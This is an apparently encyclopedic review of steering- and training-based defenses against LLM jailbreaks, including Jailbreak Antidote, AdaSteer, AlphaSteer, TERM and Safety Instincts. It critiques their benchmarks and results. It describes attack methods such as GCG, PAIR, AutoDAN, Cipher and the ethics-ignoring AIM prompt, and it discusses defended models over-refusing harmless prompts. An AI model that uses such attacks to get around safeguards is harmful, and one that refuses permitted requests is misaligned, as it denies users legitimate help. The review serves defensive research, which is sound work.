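To compute the DSR, Shen and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rate each answer from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 10 (a full answer to the harmful request). Only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak, so an answer rated 9 could contain most of what the attacker wanted and still count as a successful defense. This rule raises the DSR of every method, and it could especially favor one that makes harmful answers vaguer without stopping them. Llama-3-70B was one of the nine models tested, so it graded its own answers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations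 Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare defenses fairly. Both concerns apply to this test, which used 100 requests and a single model as judge.

The win rate was measured on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. Shen and colleagues describe the win rate as the percentage of benign prompts on which the defense left performance unaffected. That is misleading, because under that definition an undefended model would score 100% instead of 50%.

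### The main results

The table compares Jailbreak Antidote with SemanticSmoothLLM, the rival with the highest DSR on seven of the nine models. All figures are percentages, and each DSR is an average over the attacks.

| Model | DSR, no defense | DSR, SemanticSmoothLLM | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, SemanticSmoothLLM | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 31.8 | 52.0 |
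| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 31.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 81.9 | 95.5 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 88.1 | 99.4 | 31.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 26.6 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 33.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 83.9 | 100 | 34.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 72.3 | 93.9 | 30.4 | 52.8 |

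Jailbreak Antidote has the highest defense success rate (DSR) of the seven defenses on five of the nine models. Its lead of 8.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B is too large to attribute to chance, but its lead on Gemma-2-9B is only 1.3 points, about what chance alone could produce with roughly 1,000 answers. SemanticSmoothLLM blocks more on the other four models, but its answers to ordinary requests are much worse.

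The strongest result is that Jailbreak Antidote raises the DSR while leaving the win rate nearly unchanged. Its win rate is slightly above 50% on eight models, but this is weak evidence that the defense improves ordinary answers. The perplexity filter also has a win rate above 50% on seven models, reaching 52.2%, although it passes ordinary prompts to the model unaltered and so cannot improve the answers. Random variation in the answers or the judging apparently adds a point or two, and most of Jailbreak Antidote's gain is of that size. Correcting for the judge's possible preference for longer answers changes Jailbreak Antidote's win rates by half a point at most.

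Shen and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B on two standard tests with fixed answers, and the defense did no visible harm. The score went from 66.7% to 67.4% on MMLU, the exam questions used in *StressPrompt*, and from 82.2% to 82.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The 66.7% score is also close to Meta's own figure and nearly twice the neutral-prompt score in *StressPrompt*, which is further evidence that something was wrong with the test setup in *StressPrompt*.

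The table also probably contains a row copied by mistake, which would leave at most eight independent results. All eight DSR figures, including those for the five rivals not shown here, are identical for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, as are six of the seven measured win rates. The match also appears in the appendix. Coincidence is very unlikely because the two models come from different companies and differ greatly in size.

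Shen and colleagues use these two models to argue that small or old models have less capacity to encode safety information. The other rows offer little support for this. Llama-3-8B reaches 99.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model of the same size, reaches only 78.0%. Qwen-2-7B does slightly better than Qwen-2-72B, which has ten times as many parameters.

Another problem is how Shen and colleagues chose α. For each model, they found the range in which its text stayed coherent and tried 20 values within it. The range reaches 0.5 for Llama-3-70B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B, so each model needs its own value. They do not explain how they picked the value behind each row of the table. If they picked it after seeing the test scores, the table compares Jailbreak Antidote at its best setting with competing defenses that ran only at their original settings. Choosing α on separate prompts would have removed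 this doubt.

Shen's team also combined the method with models that other researchers had retrained for safety. A retrained Llama-3-8B had a defense success rate of 77.0% alone and 99.6% with Jailbreak Antidote. The ordinary Llama-3-8B reached 99.4% with Jailbreak Antidote, so retraining added only 0.2 points. Retraining helped more on Gemma-2-9B, where the combination reached 83.6%, compared with 64.2% for retraining alone and 78.1% for Jailbreak Antidote alone.

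### Running time and refusals

Jailbreak Antidote requires little computation. Finding the safety direction took 40 seconds for Gemma-2-2B and five and a half minutes for Qwen-2-72B, on one or two data-center GPUs. After that, the program only adds a stored vector. On AlpacaEval, the defended models took 0.97 to 1.04 times as long as the undefended ones. On JailbreakBench, they took 0.79 to 0.98 times as long, because a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmoothLLM were much slower, since they process several copies of each prompt.

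The main drawback is over-refusal. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an attacker requests a racist letter about a coworker's marriage. With α = 0, the model refuses the direct request but complies when the attacker asks how people wrote such letters in the past. At 0.14 it offers only historical context, and at 0.28 it refuses the attack while still writing a friendly letter of congratulation for another user. At 0.51 it refuses to write the friendly letter too, so the useful range in this example is narrow. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a negative α weakens the model's safety.

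Shen and colleagues measured the same trade-off on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. As α rose, the models refused more ordinary requests and their win rates fell. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", which misses evasive answers and refusals that begin politely.

AlpacaEval is also an easy test for over-refusal, because few everyday instructions sound dangerous. A defense is more likely to wrongly refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, like the programmer's question about killing a process. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless prompts on topics similar to those of its harmful ones, but Shen and colleagues used only the harmful half in their main experiment. Their win rates are therefore weak evidence of how the defended models handle borderline requests.

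### Attacks on the defended model

In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues mostly reused attack prompts that had succeeded in earlier studies. This made it practical to test many combinations of models, attacks and defenses. But a real attacker can revise a prompt after the defended model refuses it, and a small change may be enough for it to succeed.

They therefore ran a smaller test with adaptive attacks, which search for new prompts against the defended model. They fixed d, m and α and used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN to generate the prompts. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by repeatedly selecting and recombining the most successful ones. The table gives the DSR without and with Jailbreak Antidote.

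| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46 → 83 | 78 → 91 | 67 → 86 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70 → 86 | 85 → 93 | 76 → 87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73 → 93 | 89 → 95 | 78 → 91 |

The defense helps in all nine cases, most of all for Llama-2-7B against GCG, but it is clearly weaker than in the main table. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the reused attacks and 5% to 9% of the adaptive ones. Llama-3-8B is the only model in both experiments, so the results don't show whether Llama-3-70B would keep its perfect score against adaptive attacks.

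The adaptive attacks were also not especially strong. Without any defense, Llama-3-8B resisted 73% to 89% of them, compared with an average of 68.9% for the reused prompts. All three are general-purpose attacks, and none specifically targets the safety direction. Shen and colleagues concede that defending against an attacker who explicitly exploits the changes to the hidden states remains an open problem.

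## Tests by other groups and later defenses, 2025–2026

In 2025, two teams with rival defenses tested Jailbreak Antidote. Both found that it made models safer, but on some models it blocked fewer attacks and harmed ordinary answers more than Guobin Shen's team had reported. Zhao, Guo and colleagues published their results in *AdaSteer* in April, and Sheng, Changshuo Shen and colleagues published theirs in *AlphaSteer* in June. Weixiang Zhao, An Zhang and Tat-Seng Chua worked on both papers.

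*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists results for Jailbreak Antidote, but its figures match those in *AdaSteer* for every attack on all three models, so the two papers count as one measurement.

### How Jailbreak Antidote did

The table gives the average defense success rate (DSR) without and with Jailbreak Antidote, in percent. Shen's team did not test Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Shen's team | Zhao and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
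|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 → 78.0 | 38.1 → 76.6 | 48.0 → 76.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 → 78.1 | 30.3 → 41.6 | 24.7 → 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 41.4 → 69.6 | 20.6 → 47.1 |

With the defense, Llama-3.1-8B ends up between 76% and 78% in all three tests. The starting points differ so much that the close match is partly luck, but the defense clearly works on this model.

On Gemma-2-9B, Jailbreak Antidote did much worse than in Shen's test. About two-thirds of the gain that Zhao and colleagues measured came from one attack, ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a task such as improving code. The defense made no difference against three of the other six attacks.

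Sheng and colleagues report an average DSR of 43.9% for Gemma, but the seven figures behind it average 29.9%. One of them, the DSR of 1% against GCG, is probably a misprint. If the 1 stands for 1.00, or 100%, the average is 44.0%, close to the one reported.

Both later teams used two attacks that Shen's team did not: ReNeLLM and Cipher, which encodes the request. Zhao and colleagues also translated requests into less common languages.

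The two groups also judged answers differently. Shen's team counted an answer as a jailbreak only if the judge gave it the top harm score of 10. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the answer explicitly rejected the question, so a garbled answer counted as a failed defense in their test, though it would be a success under Shen's rule. This may be why all three undefended models score 0% against Cipher in Zhao's test, because a model that cannot handle the code may reply with nonsense instead of refusing.

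Both later teams used AIM, a fixed text that tells the model to ignore ethics, with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and both used GPT-4o as the judge. Yet undefended Qwen2.5-7B blocked 92% of these prompts in one test and 25% in the other. Because the results differ so much, it makes more sense to compare how much a defense changes the score within each test than to compare final scores between tests.

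The choice of α could also matter. Each model needs its own value, so a rival team could easily pick a poor one. If α was too small, the defense would block few attacks but also do little damage to ordinary answers. That doesn't fit the Gemma results of Sheng and colleagues, where ordinary answers got clearly worse. An α that was too large might explain those results, because it makes the text incoherent.

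### The cost to ordinary answers

Shen's team measured win rates of 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 47.4% for Gemma-2-9B, where 50% means no change. The later teams mostly found lower win rates. They also used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which fills a gap in Shen's experiments. The win-rate column in the table shows results with Jailbreak Antidote, and the other columns compare the models without and with it. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. All figures are percentages.

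| Model | Win rate, Zhao and colleagues | Win rate, Sheng and colleagues | XSTest refusals, Zhao and colleagues | XSTest refusals, Sheng and colleagues | GSM8K score, Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 | 47.3 | 7.2 → 12.8 | 7.6 → 15.2 | 81 → 81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.3 | 36.8 | 16.8 → 22.0 | 18.0 → 29.2 | 79 → 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 32.4 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 2.8 → 10.8 | 96 → 78 |

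Zhao and colleagues label their XSTest figures as OKTest, a similar set of 300 prompts. The percentages give whole numbers of prompts only if the set has 250, and Dang and colleagues label the same figures as XSTest.

The increase in over-refusal is the best supported of the new findings, because the two tests gave nearly the same results for the undefended models and over-refusal rose on every model in both. The evidence for a loss in mathematics comes from only one test, but the loss is large, with Qwen2.5-7B dropping 18 points on GSM8K and 11 on the harder MATH. Shen's team had found no loss on two other benchmarks with fixed answers, but they ran those only on Llama-3-8B. The closely related Llama-3.1-8B also lost little in the new test, dropping two points on MATH and none on GSM8K.

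Sheng and colleagues compared four existing defenses. Jailbreak Antidote had the lowest defense success rate on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it reduced those models' scores on harmless tasks the least. CAST, which steers only when a prompt resembles harmful ones, scored 0% on both sets of math problems, apparently because it misclassified them as harmful requests.

### One push for every prompt

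Both teams object that Jailbreak Antidote adds the same vector at the same strength to every prompt's hidden state. A well-disguised attack may need a stronger adjustment than a crude one, and a harmless request needs none. Sheng and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding an ordinary refusal vector to every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then blocked 100% of the attacks but complied with only 4% of the XSTest prompts.

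AdaSteer's remedy is to vary the strength. Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that a model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. The result is a rejection direction. They found an almost straight-line relationship between a prompt's position p along this direction and the push it needs. The farther the prompt lies on the side of compliance, the larger the push:

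λᵣ = w · p + b

Here λᵣ is the strength of the push, and w and b are constants fitted for each model.

This formula alone would also push harmless requests toward refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average positions of the seven attacks run from −26 for GCG to −75 for AutoDAN, and everyday requests from AlpacaEval fall in between, at −51. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a harmfulness direction, which separates harmless from harmful prompts among those the model answers. Along it, the attacks average between −13 and −26 and the harmless prompts between +6 and +18. A prompt's position there sets λ_c, the strength of a second push, toward compliance:

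h′ = h + λᵣ vᵣ + λ_c v_c

AdaSteer measures each prompt along two directions, rejection and harmfulness. Its formula for v_c projects the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction, so at any given layer both pushes lie along the same line and can cancel each other.

AdaSteer reached an average DSR of 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, 91.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 85.9% on Gemma-2-9B, with win rates of 48% to 50%. With AdaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 98% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest, but this fell to 74% when the push toward compliance was removed. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer raised over-refusal on these prompts from 5.0% to 8.9%, a larger increase than Jailbreak Antidote caused.

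The comparison also favors AdaSteer somewhat. Zhao and colleagues tuned it on four popular jailbreak prompts from the same website as AIM, while Jailbreak Antidote finds its direction without any jailbreaks. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters.

### A matrix that ignores harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, which computes a different push from each hidden state:

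h′ = h + λ Δh

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They collect the hidden states of many harmless prompts and find the directions in which those states have almost no component, called the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything else from a hidden state. They then use linear regression to find a matrix that turns what remains of the harmful states into r, with a penalty on large entries to avoid overfitting. Δ is the product of this matrix and P.

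Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the second is zero for every harmless prompt in the sample, as in (1, 0) and (3, 0). P then keeps only the second number. If a harmful prompt has the state (2, 1) and r is (4, 2), the regression without its penalty gives a Δ that multiplies the second number by (4, 2). The harmful prompt gets the full push, (4, 2), and a harmless prompt at (3, 0) gets none. But a new harmless prompt at (2, 0.5) gets half the push because its second number isn't zero, so the protection depends on how well the sample represents other harmless prompts.

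AlphaSteer had an average DSR of 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, 97.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% on Gemma-2-9B. Its win rate was about 48% on all three models. With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95% on GSM8K, one point lower than without a defense. Refusals on XSTest rose by one to three points. These results are good evidence that much of the damage from fixed steering is avoidable. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

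### Control without a safety direction

TERM, from November 2026, monitors attention instead of using a safety direction. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. Dang and colleagues measure how evenly the model spreads these weights, using an entropy that runs from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal on all). They use the value at the end of the prompt as a baseline. If attention becomes more spread out than this while the model writes its answer, a control signal C rises from 0 toward 1.

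TERM then takes the update R that one layer adds to the hidden state and multiplies it by a factor ω:

h_out = h_in + ωR, with ω = 1 − βC, limited to the range from −1 to 1

With the usual setting of β = 9, ω falls to zero when C reaches 0.11 and to −1 when C reaches 0.22. A fairly weak signal can therefore reverse the layer's whole update for the most recent tokens, so TERM works almost like a switch. TERM needs this reversal, because the average DSR on Llama-3.1-8B was only 41.7% when ω could not go below zero. Dang and colleagues show that TERM moves the hidden states of GCG attacks toward refusal and those of XSTest prompts away from it. It remains unclear why reversing a layer's update has these opposite effects.

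The reported defense success rate was 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B. Over-refusal rates were 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8%, respectively, lower than without any defense. GSM8K scores fell by up to 3.8 points.

TERM's lead over older defenses is probably smaller than it looks. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B scores 0% against Cipher in the main comparison, the same figure as in *AdaSteer*. But two weakened versions of TERM scored 99% against Cipher even though they blocked none of the AIM attacks. The team's own runs apparently used different Cipher prompts or more lenient judging.

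TERM also barely helped some models. On Qwen3-8B, the DSR rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%. On Qwen3-14B, TERM stopped 15.9% of the attack prompts that had worked before, but 8.6% that the undefended model had blocked now succeeded. Dang and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the defense, or unfold over several turns, to future work.

### Safety Instincts: training on the model's own confidence

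Guobin Shen's next safety method retrains the model instead of adjusting its hidden states. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, builds on the observation that chat models usually predict their words with more certainty when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply.

They measure certainty by response entropy, which is the average entropy over all tokens in the answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy of that step is −Σ p log p. The entropy is about 0.13 if one token has a probability of 97% and another 3%, and 1.39 if four tokens have 25% each.

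In 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four models, harmful answers had a higher average entropy than safe ones (1.16 versus 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.02 versus 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B). Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier safety training, which repeatedly trains models on a small number of refusal phrases. They also write that models "know" when to refuse, but this repetition explains the gap without any such knowledge.

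The entropies of harmful and safe answers overlap considerably. If they followed bell curves, a random harmful answer would have a higher entropy than a random safe one about 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Safety Instincts uses this gap as a training signal:

1. The model writes four answers to a prompt.
2. Each answer gets its negative entropy as a reward, so the most confident answer scores highest.
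3. The training program compares each reward with the average of the four. With entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2, the average is 0.8, so the first two answers beat it.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

The main models went through 30 rounds of this, with about 15,000 prompts in total. The method needs no human ratings or separate model to judge safety, but it depends on earlier human work because the model must already refuse confidently. The prompts also come from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward does not measure harm, so on other prompts it would strengthen whatever answers the model already gives confidently.

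Control experiments support the idea that confidence drives the improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy reward raised the DSR from 84.3% to 99.1%. Random rewards barely changed it (85.2%), and rewarding high entropy instead lowered it to 72.1%.

### How safe are the retrained models?

Across 20 attacks, each of the four models retrained with Safety Instincts had an average DSR of at least 98.7%. The best of the usual training methods was direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and reached 96.0% to 98.2%. It made ordinary answers worse, with a win rate of 31.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, against 51.9% for Safety Instincts. Scores in mathematics and coding stayed about the same or rose slightly after training with Safety Instincts.

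The attacks in this test were fairly weak. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B blocked 84.3% of them, far more than in any of the three tests of Jailbreak Antidote. Shen and colleagues generated most of the prompts against Llama-3.1-8B and reused them on the other models.

They also ran three attacks that adapt to the retrained model. The two Llama models blocked every attack from GCG and from RandomSearch, which tries random changes to a prompt and keeps those that help. The Qwen models blocked 94% to 97% of GCG attacks but only 71% to 89% of RandomSearch attacks. So the abstract's claim of a DSR above 89% "from static prompts to adaptive attacks" does not hold for every model and attack.

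Over-refusal is the main risk, because a model can get a high reward by giving the same confident refusal to everything. Shen and colleagues warn of this. When training went on too long, models began to refuse harmless questions, and their math scores fell. A weaker penalty for departing from the original model raised the DSR to 99.7%, but lowered scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test.

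The paper reports no results on XSTest or a similar benchmark, so it is unknown how often the model refuses harmless requests at the recommended 30 rounds. One of the paper's examples suggests that this should be measured. A prompt asks for illegal "insider tips" on football betting for a story. The original model lists things such as player injuries and coaching changes, while the retrained model refuses. The paper presents this as a success, although the original answer contains little that could help a criminal.

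### PandaGuard and Shen's stated aims

Shen and colleagues ran their safety tests with PandaGuard, which Shen's group released in 2025. They combined the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with the 20 attacks and calculated how often each model refused.

The team also checked whether the choice of judge mattered. One judge was a simple rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", and the others were language models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The judges' ratings correlated at above 0.85, and Safety Instincts ranked first with every judge. The DSR varied with the judge, especially for attacks like GCG, where more jailbreaks counted as successful under the phrase rule. With the language models as judges, a defense succeeded only if the answer scored below 5 out of 10, a much stricter standard than in the Jailbreak Antidote paper.

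On his homepage, Shen says he aims for AI systems that are "not only powerful but also interpretable and reliable", and he names jailbreaks and hallucinations as failures he wants to prevent. *Safety Instincts* argues that developers can make models safer by strengthening what they have already learned, with less human supervision as the models become more capable.

Shen is also second author of CVC, a large collection of rules about Chinese values for aligning language models. In 2026 he was lead author of VESPO, a method that makes reinforcement learning more stable when a language model trains on answers from an earlier version of itself. Hugging Face has since added VESPO to TRL, its software library for training language models.
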